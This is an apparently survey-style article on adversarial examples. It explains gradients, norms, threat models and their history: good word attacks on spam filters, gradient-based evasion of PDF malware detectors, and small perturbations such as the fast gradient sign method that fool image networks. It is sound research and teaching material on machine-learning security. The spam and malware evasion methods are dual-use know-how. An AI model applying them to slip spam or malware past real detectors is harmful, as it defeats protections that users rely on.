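# Adversarial examples: attacks on neural network classifiers, from images to text, tables and other discrete data

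## Classifiers, gradients and distances: what the rest requires

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, give the wrong answer. In the best-known cases, pixel changes too faint for a person to notice make an image classifier misidentify the object in a photograph. A spammer who rewords a message to get past a filter also produces an adversarial example, as does an applicant who adjusts a few entries on a loan form to turn a refusal into an approval. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, give two reasons for studying such inputs: attackers might use them to exploit learning systems, and their existence shows that these systems are not robust, which may rule them out for some uses.

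### From an input to class scores

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel; a colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. We write this list as x, a vector with d entries, or equivalently a point in d-dimensional space. A classifier f assigns every such point to one of k classes.

A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. The last layer produces k numbers, called class scores or logits, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax formula converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each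 score and dividing each result by their total. People usually read these numbers as probabilities, though a network that gives a class 0.99 is not necessarily right in 99 of 100 such cases.

A toy classifier with one layer, three input pixels and two classes, A and B, illustrates the arithmetic. The score for A is x₂ + x₃, and the score for B is x₁ + x₂. The image x = (4, 1, 6) scores 7 for A and 5 for B, so the classifier chooses A, with softmax probabilities of 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B.

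### The loss and its two gradients

A loss function measures how poorly the scores match the correct label y. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss for the toy image is 0.13 if the correct class is A and 2.13 if it is B.

Training adjusts the weights, written θ, until the loss L(θ, x, y) is small on average. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the goal as minimizing the average loss over the distribution that generates the data. Nobody knows that distribution, so in practice training minimizes the average loss over a set of labelled examples. The average loss can be very low even when the loss at particular points, including points right beside a training example, is very high, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent this.

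The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each quantity it depends on increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss also depends on the input x, so an attacker can hold the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to x, written ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel. Backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers, can find ∇ₓL with roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step.

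For the toy image with label A, the input gradient is (0.12, 0, −0.12). Brightening the first pixel raises the loss and brightening the third lowers it. The second pixel has no effect because it adds the same amount to both scores. To make the classifier miss the A, an attacker would therefore brighten the first pixel and darken the third. Adding δ = (3, 0, −4) produces the image (7, 1, 2), which scores 3 for A and 8 for B. The classifier's answer changes from A to B, and the loss for label A rises to 5.01.

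The toy model is easy to attack because its input gradient points in the same direction everywhere. In a deep network the direction changes from point to point, so a gradient computed at one point may mislead an attacker who takes a large step.

### Four ways to measure a change

The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, δ. To call a perturbation small, one needs a way of measuring it, and the usual measures belong to the family of L_p norms. For a number p of 1 or more, the formula is

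‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the L_1 and L_2 norms. The L_∞ norm is the formula's limit as p goes to infinity, and it equals the largest absolute value of any entry. L_0 counts the nonzero entries. It is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count unchanged, but it is still called one. The four values for δ = (3, 0, −4) are as follows.

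| Norm | Calculation | Value | What a limit on it restricts in an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_0 | two entries differ from zero | 2 | how many entries change, by any amount |
| L_1 | 3 + 0 + 4 | 7 | the total amount of change |
| L_2 | √(9 + 0 + 16) | 5 | the straight-line distance between the two images |
| L_∞ | largest of 3, 0 and 4 | 4 | the change to any one entry |

Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm. The toy classifier switches to B once the first pixel's value minus the third's has risen by a little more than 2. An attacker can spread this change over two pixels, with (1.1, 0, −1.1), or concentrate it in one, with (2.2, 0, 0). Both perturbations have an L_1 norm of 2.2. The concentrated change is smaller by L_0 (one altered pixel against two), but the spread change is smaller by L_2 (1.56 against 2.2) and L_∞ (1.1 against 2.2).

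The L_p ball around x is the set of all inputs whose difference from x has an L_p norm of at most ε, the attacker's budget. The L_∞ ball is a cube because each pixel may change by up to ε regardless of the others, while the L_2 ball is round. A classifier that resists attacks within one ball may fail within another, so *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) tests ballot-reading classifiers against six attacks with different norm constraints, some of which limit both the number of altered pixels and the size of each alteration.

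### The attack problem in general

An attacker starts with a classifier f, an input x with correct label y, and a set S(x) of permitted alterations of x. The task is to find an x′ in S(x) for which f(x′) ≠ y.

A classifier's answer jumps from one class to another and has no useful slope, so an attacker who wants to use gradients works with the loss instead and looks for the x′ in S(x) that maximizes L(θ, x′, y). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write the problem this way in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using a set of allowed perturbations to represent the attacker's power. Serban and colleagues use a second form, in which the attacker has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The first form is suited to testing whether a model withstands perturbations within a given budget, while the second measures how far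 a particular input is from the nearest mistake.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) allows S(x) to be any set and gives the L_∞ ball as one example. For images, researchers mostly choose an L_p ball. For a sentence, S(x) might contain every version in which synonyms replace some of the words. For a malicious program, it might contain every program that still does the same damage. S(x) changes with the type of data, and so does the search method. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that gradient methods apply directly to images because images have a continuous domain. Text is discrete, so a small step along the gradient from one word usually ends at a point that corresponds to no word. They also report that in network security, methods built for continuous data produce infeasible examples, meaning altered inputs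 that could not exist as real traffic or programs.

The attack problem is also defined with y as the correct label for every member of S(x), so the set should contain only meaning-preserving changes, after which a competent person would still give the input its original label. Whether the toy image (7, 1, 2) is still an A depends on the picture and cannot be calculated from the classifier's weights.

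*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes what an attacker may submit in terms of human perception and the attacker's purpose rather than mathematical norms. Its tightest rule allows only changes that a person cannot detect by comparing the result with the original. A looser rule permits visible changes as long as the content survives, as when someone illegally streaming a boxing match evades a copyright detector by cropping the picture in a way viewers don't mind. Under both rules, the attacker has to work from a given starting point. Under the other rules, the attacker has no given starting point and may have to supply an input that looks real to a human observer, or one with a required content or function (any picture of a cat, or any program that works as malware), or may face no restriction at all.

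### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Researchers use the term in a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is an input that the model classifies correctly, perturbed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) still refers to imperceptible changes that flip a prediction. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an adversarial example mathematically as a point x′ = x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, where the norm and the radius ε are part of the specification. Taken literally, this definition also covers unperturbed inputs that the model gets wrong, since δ may be zero.

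Gilmer and colleagues use the term in the broad sense, which they take from earlier work by their co-author Ian Goodfellow and others. An adversarial example is then any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", whether or not it resembles another input. This definition suits their argument that small perturbations are a poor model of most real attacks.

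Each definition covers cases that the other excludes. The cropped boxing match is an adversarial example only in the broad sense, because cropping changes many pixels by large amounts. A misclassified point within ε of a correctly classified photograph satisfies Zhao's formula even if nobody designed it. A definition between the two works best across different kinds of data. Under it, an adversarial example is an existing input that somebody has altered on purpose and that the classifier now gets wrong, though the alteration may be large.

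That is close to the wording of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a reference taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified test input that induces misclassification or misbehaviour once the model is in use. They call the attack evasion, and write that the adversary aims to generate samples whose classification can change to any class the attacker chooses, "often with only minimal perturbation". The perturbation is therefore typically small, but it doesn't have to be. They separate evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with training, for example by planting bad data. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, open for comment until 18 December, that focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which carry out tasks by taking actions.

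### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. S(x) covers the last of these.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute the input gradient exactly. Few outsiders have such access to a commercial system. Vassilev and colleagues give the main reason for studying white-box attacks anyway, which is that they test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In their definition, the attacker also knows about any defences and can design the attack around them.

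In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model, so the options depend largely on its outputs. Some systems return a score for every class, others return only the winning label, and the owner may limit the number of queries. An attacker who cannot query the model at all can still build a substitute and attack that, relying on transfer, which means that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Some authors add a gray-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing a network's design but not its weights.

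A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. The untargeted attacker raises the loss for the correct label y, and the targeted attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label. The two kinds of attack are equivalent when there are only two classes, as in spam filtering. The distinction matters when there are a thousand, because an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of dog for a similar breed, which may not be useful to the attacker.

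### Robust accuracy and the image datasets

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. The figure means little unless the attack is specified. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist L_∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and measured 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack but 64% against weaker black-box attacks that relied on transfer. Ideally, we would know the share of inputs x for which the model misclassifies nothing in S(x). A failed attack does not prove that S(x) is free of mistakes, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on that share, and a better attack can only lower the limit.

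Most of the image results come from three public datasets. MNIST has classes of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and the usual version of ImageNet has a thousand classes of objects and animals. ImageNet photographs vary in size, and researchers commonly crop them to 224 × 224 pixels before classification, though some networks take larger crops.

| Dataset | Classes | Input | Numbers per input (d) |
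|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 28 × 28, grey | 784 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 224 × 224, colour (common crop) | 150,528 |

These dimensions affect how strict an L_2 budget is. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so an L_∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum. If every value changes by the full amount, the L_2 norm of the perturbation is 8/255 times the square root of d, which is about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. By this measure, the same L_2 budget would be seven times stricter on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

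## 2004–2013: evading spam filters and malware detectors

Spammers were altering messages to fool classifiers before researchers had a theory of it. In *So Far, So Good*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) reported seeing spam designed to get past Bayesian filters, which classify an email by how often its words have occurred in earlier spam and in earlier legitimate mail. He wrote that spammers were trying to add words that the filter scored as good and to use fewer that it scored as bad. These tricks were not yet working, and Graham's filtering rate was still above 99.7%.

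Because text is discrete, a spammer had to add, delete or replace whole words. A typical filter recorded which words from its vocabulary appeared in an email.

### Good words

Naive Bayes, the most popular kind of spam filter at the time, gives each word a weight, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. The weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. It is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class, which allows the weights to be simply added.

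Suppose a spam filter adds up the scores of the words in an email and blocks the email if the total is above 1. An advertisement containing "offer" (+2.0) and "free" (+1.5) scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" (−1.2), "thesis" (−0.9) and "agenda" (−0.8) at the bottom, the total falls to 0.6 and the email passes with the advertisement intact. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gave this kind of attack its name.

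The spammer could instead delete "free" and add only "meeting", which gives a score of 0.8. This takes two changes rather than three, but the email loses a selling point. If adding a word carries a penalty of 1 and deleting a selling word carries a penalty of 3, the three additions are the better option, with a total penalty of 3 rather than 4.

### A game with costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to an email has a cost, and each spam message that gets through earns the adversary a fixed gain. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain. A spammer therefore won't change an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

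Finding the set of changes that takes the least effort is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the word weights to a grid and built up a near-optimal solution one feature at a time. When the spammer can only add words and each addition takes the same effort, the problem is easy to solve by adding the words with the most negative weights first.

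The classifier then adjusts to the adversary's strategy. Given the adversary's costs, it can compute which spam messages the adversary would have disguised as a particular legitimate-looking message. It adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam, so an email with just enough good words to pass is now rated more likely to be spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the game on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, setting the adversary's gain high enough to justify adding up to 20 words. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the adversary added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while a filter that anticipated the adversary missed 93. Replacing words with synonyms worked less well against the ordinary filter, which missed 408, but better against the filter that anticipated the adversary,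 which missed 164.

These results rest on the generous assumptions that each side knew the other's costs and gains and that the adversary did not expect the filter to adapt. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep playing the version in which spammers add words, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. The filter stopped treating good words as signs of legitimate email once spammers overused them, so spammers dropped those words, and the words then became useful again.

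### How much an outsider can learn

Real spammers do not know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a cheap evasion without them. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can send test messages to an account behind the filter to see which arrive. The cost of a message x is

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

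where xᵃ is the message the spammer would ideally send and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i. If every price is 1 and the features are words, this is the number of words changed, or the L_0 distance from the ideal message.

For a linear classifier with continuous features, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired, with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker first locates the decision boundary by turning the blocked message into the passing one, one feature at a time, until the filter's classification changes. Starting near the boundary, the attacker then moves each feature separately until the classification changes again, and uses the distance required to work out that feature's weight relative to the others. The best evasion changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

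Words are harder because each is either present or absent, so an attacker cannot adjust one gradually until the filter's verdict flips. Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a given word can affect the verdict is NP-complete. But the attacker doesn't need to know this if every difference from the ideal spam message counts equally. Starting from the legitimate message, the attacker removes these differences one at a time, or replaces two with one new one, and keeps each edit only if the filter still passes the result. When no such edit remains, the message has at most twice the minimum number of differences. If a passing message with fewer than half as many differences existed, its most helpful difference would outweigh the two least helpful ones in the current message, and the attacker would have found that swap.

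Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two classes directly. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median successful attack changed 23 words for naive Bayes and 10 for maximum entropy, and no successful attack changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. However, the attacks needed many queries, with medians of 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Limiting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut these medians to 25,000 and 10,000 but required a few more word changes.

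A spammer sending millions of messages can find one list of good words and reuse it, which takes far fewer queries per message than finding new words each time. In their study of good word attacks, Lowd and Meek measured how many good words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
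|---|---|---|
| Compares word frequencies in public texts and in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests words and keeps the first good ones | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Tests words and looks for the best ones | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter on unaltered mail, but it was easier to defeat with test messages. It had more words with large negative weights, so adding a few well-chosen words lowered a message's spam score more.

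Adding random dictionary words backfired against both filters, because spammers had padded so many emails with them that the average dictionary word had become evidence of spam. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tested two other filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They made 1,000 variants of one short spam message by adding 100 common English words to each, and SpamBayes accepted 943 of them as legitimate. Random dictionary words also worked against SpamBayes when enough were added. CRM114 caught every variant of either kind.

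Frequent retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. Lists of tested words got 63% of previously blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter and nearly all of it past a maximum entropy filter. After retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the attackers in this test kept using the same word lists, and Lowd and Meek could only hope that filters would retrain faster than spammers found new ones.

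### A taxonomy of attacks

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks by influence, specificity and the kind of security violation. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack only probes or exploits the trained classifier. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which shares its title with a later NIST report, added privacy attacks, which extract confidential information from the classifier.

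A good word attack is exploratory and violates integrity, while poisoning is causative. Barreno and colleagues call an attack "targeted" if it focuses on particular inputs, not if it aims at a particular wrong class.

### Following the gradient past a malware detector

The attacks on spam filters exploited linear classifiers, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. Biggio and Roli (2017) report in *Wild Patterns* that Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013, and that the pair's most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files. Biggio and Roli argue that this strategy suited linear classifiers, so the result showed little about attacks designed for nonlinear ones.

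Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, designed such an attack. It applies to any classifier with a differentiable score g(x), which is positive for inputs that the classifier considers malicious and negative for those it considers legitimate. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker solves

minimize F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

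Here ĝ is the classifier's score, or the attacker's estimate of it. The attacker pushes the score as low as possible instead of stopping just below zero, because a defender could catch a borderline sample by moving the threshold slightly.

The sum runs over n samples that the classifier considers legitimate. The function k is largest when x equals xᵢ and decreases with distance, at a rate set by h. The sum is high where legitimate samples are crowded together, so subtracting it pulls x towards them, with a strength set by λ. Biggio and colleagues call this the mimicry term, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic. It helps because a search that only follows the gradient of ĝ may stall where the score is too flat, or move into a region with hardly any training data, where the attacker's estimate of the score is unreliable.

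The last part of the formula limits the distance d from the original sample to d_max. At each step, the algorithm moves x a fixed distance against the gradient of F. If this takes x beyond d_max, the algorithm projects x back onto the boundary of the permitted region. The algorithm stops once F no longer falls appreciably. For discrete features, the attacker can choose the permitted neighbouring point whose change from x aligns best with the negative gradient.

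Biggio and colleagues first illustrated the method on MNIST digits, altering a "3" so that a classifier would label it a "7". The classifier, trained on 100 images, was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They limited the total change, measured by the L_1 norm, to 5,000 grey levels, enough to turn about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Without the mimicry term, the altered image fooled the classifier but only weakly resembled a 7. Adding the term made the image look like a mixture of a 3 and a 7, so a person might no longer have called it a 3.

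The main experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file, where keywords label the file's objects. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. The bound d_max was the most keywords the attacker could add, and it ranged up to 50. Biggio and colleagues set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake and measured how many malicious files it missed.

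Adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade the linear SVM almost every time. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, until that keyword reached its maximum count. SVMs with a curved boundary took more added keywords to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust. But the networks' scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so the search stalled on most malicious files. The mimicry term gave the search a direction in these flat regions and made evasion much more successful, which showed that the networks had seemed robust partly because the search had stalled.

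The attacker did not need the detector's weights either. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on only 100 samples, labelled by the target detector, and crafted evasive samples against the substitute. Without the mimicry term, these samples evaded the target only slightly less often than those made with full knowledge of it.

The algorithm outputs a list of keyword counts, and an attacker still has to make a file that matches it. Biggio and colleagues considered this straightforward for PDFs, since an attacker can insert comments or pages to raise the counts. They warned that other features are much harder to turn back into real objects, which was a problem for later attacks on malware detectors.

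### What the attacker had to preserve

In this work, the attacker's purpose limited how an input could be changed. Lowd and Meek penalized departures from the email that makes the best sales pitch, and suggested a larger penalty for removing the product's name than for removing most other words. Wittel and Wu said the spammer had to preserve as much of the intended message as possible. Biggio and colleagues wanted the distance between the original and altered inputs to reflect the attacker's effort or expense, and noted that an altered malicious PDF must still contain a working exploit.

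The attacker did not have to hide the change from people. Someone who opens the example email can see "meeting", "thesis" and "agenda" below the advertisement, but the spammer loses nothing as long as the offer is still readable.

The costs in the experiments only approximated this requirement. Dalvi and colleagues assigned a cost of one unit to any synonym listed in WordNet, a lexical database, regardless of how well it fitted the sentence. The restriction on PDFs was firmer because it followed from the file format.

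### When the field began

Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the study of attacks on machine learning to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues' work on image networks drew wide attention. They trace it to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and note that the NIPS machine learning conference held a workshop on the subject in 2007. They argue that deep learning researchers rediscovered several known techniques, including attacks through substitute models and iterative attacks that project each step back into the permitted region. Both men co-wrote the 2013 evasion paper, so they have a stake in who gets credit, but that paper does contain both techniques.

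Biggio and Roli also acknowledge what was new in the image work. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest changes to an image that would alter the network's answer. They expected significant changes to the background or the object itself, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible. Biggio and Roli still prefer to test security by letting the attacker make changes up to a fixed limit, because an attacker who can make larger changes has no reason to stop at the smallest one that works.

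## 2013–2015: small perturbations that fool image networks

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that a network can recognize a photograph but misclassify a nearly identical one. This was unexpected, since a tiny change to the pixels does not change the object in the photograph. Szegedy and colleagues searched slightly altered versions of individual images for such errors and found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

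### Searching for the smallest change

The attack was targeted. Given an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network answer l:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ xᵢ + rᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

The limits on the pixel values, known as a box constraint, keep x + r a valid image. Because the condition f(x + r) = l has no useful slope, Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss that is low when the network favours l:

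minimize c‖r‖₂ + L(θ, x + r, l), with the same limits on the pixels.

The constant c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation r is penalized. If c is too high, the best r is close to zero and the label does not change. If c is too low, the network classifies the image as l, but the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem for many values of c and keeps the adversarial example closest to the original image, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

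Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, use a version of this search in which the constant multiplies the loss instead of the distance. They start with a constant so small that the attack fails and double it until the network gives the chosen label. They then repeatedly halve the interval between the failing and successful values, starting each attempt from the previous perturbation.

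For each value of the constant, the attack runs L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and so needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent. The attack has one unknown for each number in the image. Tabacof and Valle had 784 unknowns for MNIST and 146,523 for an ImageNet network, far fewer than the hundreds of millions of weights that networks of the time could have. The result is an approximation because the problem has many local minima, and L-BFGS may stop at one that is not the best.

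### Ostriches and illegible digits

Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and made it label photographs of various objects "ostrich". The altered photographs looked the same as the originals. The team measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value, which is the L_2 norm of r divided by √d. The average over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps between black and white.

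On MNIST, the direction of a perturbation mattered much more than its size. Adversarial distortions of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier and a small neural network to 0%. Szegedy and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times larger. This made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

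Statisticians at Carnegie Mellon University discussed the paper in November 2014, in a talk whose slides are titled *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014). The presenter thought someone should try the attack on a support vector machine, apparently unaware that Biggio and colleagues had done so in 2013. An audience member wondered whether the effect was generic in very high dimensions, where most points might lie close to some decision boundary. A month later, Google researchers published an explanation that also relied on high dimensions.

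### The same example on other networks

Szegedy and colleagues also tested adversarial examples made for one MNIST classifier on the others. The table gives the error rates for four of their six classifiers. The autoencoder network first learns to reconstruct its input and then classifies the compressed version.

| Examples made for | Linear classifier | Two layers of 100 units | Two layers of 200 units | Autoencoder network |
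|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Two layers of 100 units | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder network | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Random noise (standard deviation 0.1) | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |

Eight of the twelve transfer rates are below 10%, much lower than the paper's reputation suggests. The table omits two linear classifiers whose training penalized large weights more heavily. Fooling them took larger perturbations, which transferred better, reaching a rate of 48% on one of the deeper networks.

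In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half fooled a network trained on the other 5 to 8% of the time, compared with about 2% for noise of the same size. When they enlarged the same perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the rates rose to between 22 and 50%, while noise of that size caused errors less than 3% of the time.

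The attack accounts for much of the difference. It finds the smallest perturbation that works, so the altered image is barely across the first network's decision boundary and may fall just short of the second network's. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) later measured this gap on MNIST in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. In the adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was an average L_2 distance of 1.64 from the image, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. An attacker who makes the perturbation about a fifth larger than the first network requires can therefore expect many examples to transfer, which helps to explain why attacks through a substitute model work.

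### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" of very low probability. They suggested that random sampling around an image would almost never hit a pocket, even though there was one near virtually every test image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. Others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little regularization (measures that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely).

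Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks were too linear. A linear classifier gives an image the score w·x, the sum of each pixel times its weight. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, pixel i can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|, which it does when δᵢ = ε sign(wᵢ). The largest possible change is therefore

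w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = εmd,

where m is the average absolute weight. Adding more pixels leaves the L_∞ norm of the perturbation at ε but increases its effect on the score.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If a linear classifier's weights all have size 0.05 and each pixel can change by up to ε = 0.1, each pixel can move the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. A perturbation aligned with the weights therefore moves the score by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. If the sign of each pixel's change is random instead, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about √784 × 0.005 = 0.14. The two perturbations have the same L_∞ and L_2 norms, but the aligned one has about 28 times the effect.

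Suppose that w·x is the score for one class minus the score for the other, and that it equals 2 for the original image. The classifier then gives the first class a probability of 0.88. A perturbation with random signs typically leaves this probability between 0.86 and 0.90. Subtracting the aligned perturbation lowers the score difference to −1.92 and the probability to 0.13.

The linear account explains why linear classifiers were also vulnerable in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, which extreme nonlinearity could not explain. However, extra pixels give the attacker no relative advantage if the score of the unaltered image also grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Critics later raised this objection.

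The score does not grow that fast when the weights are random. In that case, w·x is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d (using L_2 norms), because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given image. A step of length s along w changes the score by s‖w‖, so a step of about ‖x‖/√d is enough to change the answer. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that one gradient step of this order also fools most convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) with random weights. Their proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, and it does not cover trained networks.

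### One step along the gradient

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers make them nearly so because such networks are easier to train. Close to x, the loss should then be well approximated by a linear function:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓL.

This has the same form as the linear classifier's score, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best perturbation within an L_∞ budget of ε is therefore

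δ = ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. For the earlier toy image, the gradient is (0.12, 0, −0.12), so a budget of 1.1 gives δ = (1.1, 0, −1.1), which is just enough to change the answer from A to B. For a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the sign of the gradient of the loss for the chosen label.

The method needs only one gradient, while Tabacof and Valle allowed L-BFGS up to 150 iterations for each value of its constant. Carlini and Wagner point out that the method is meant to be fast and does not look for the smallest perturbation. It changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full ε, including pixels that hardly affect the loss.

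In the best-known demonstration, the ImageNet network GoogLeNet labels a photograph "panda" with 60% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99% confidence after a perturbation with ε = 0.007. This ε was set to about the smallest brightness step that an 8-bit image can record, on the reasoning that a classifier should not react to anything finer. Goodfellow adds in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the perturbation acted on the 32-bit numbers inside the program and did not change the 8-bit version of the picture. An attacker who had to upload an ordinary image file could not have used it unchanged.

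Goodfellow and colleagues also reported error rates over whole test sets. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. The units of a radial basis function (RBF) network respond only to inputs near a particular point, so the network behaves much less linearly.

| Classifier | Dataset | ε | Error | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
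| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

The budgets are large. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white and about four times the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this budget by noting that MNIST pixels carry little information beyond "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values, so it cannot be compared directly with the others.

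The RBF network supports the linear explanation because it had almost no confidence in its many mistakes. It was a poor replacement, though, because it did not generalize well, and Goodfellow and colleagues failed to train deeper RBF networks to a low error.

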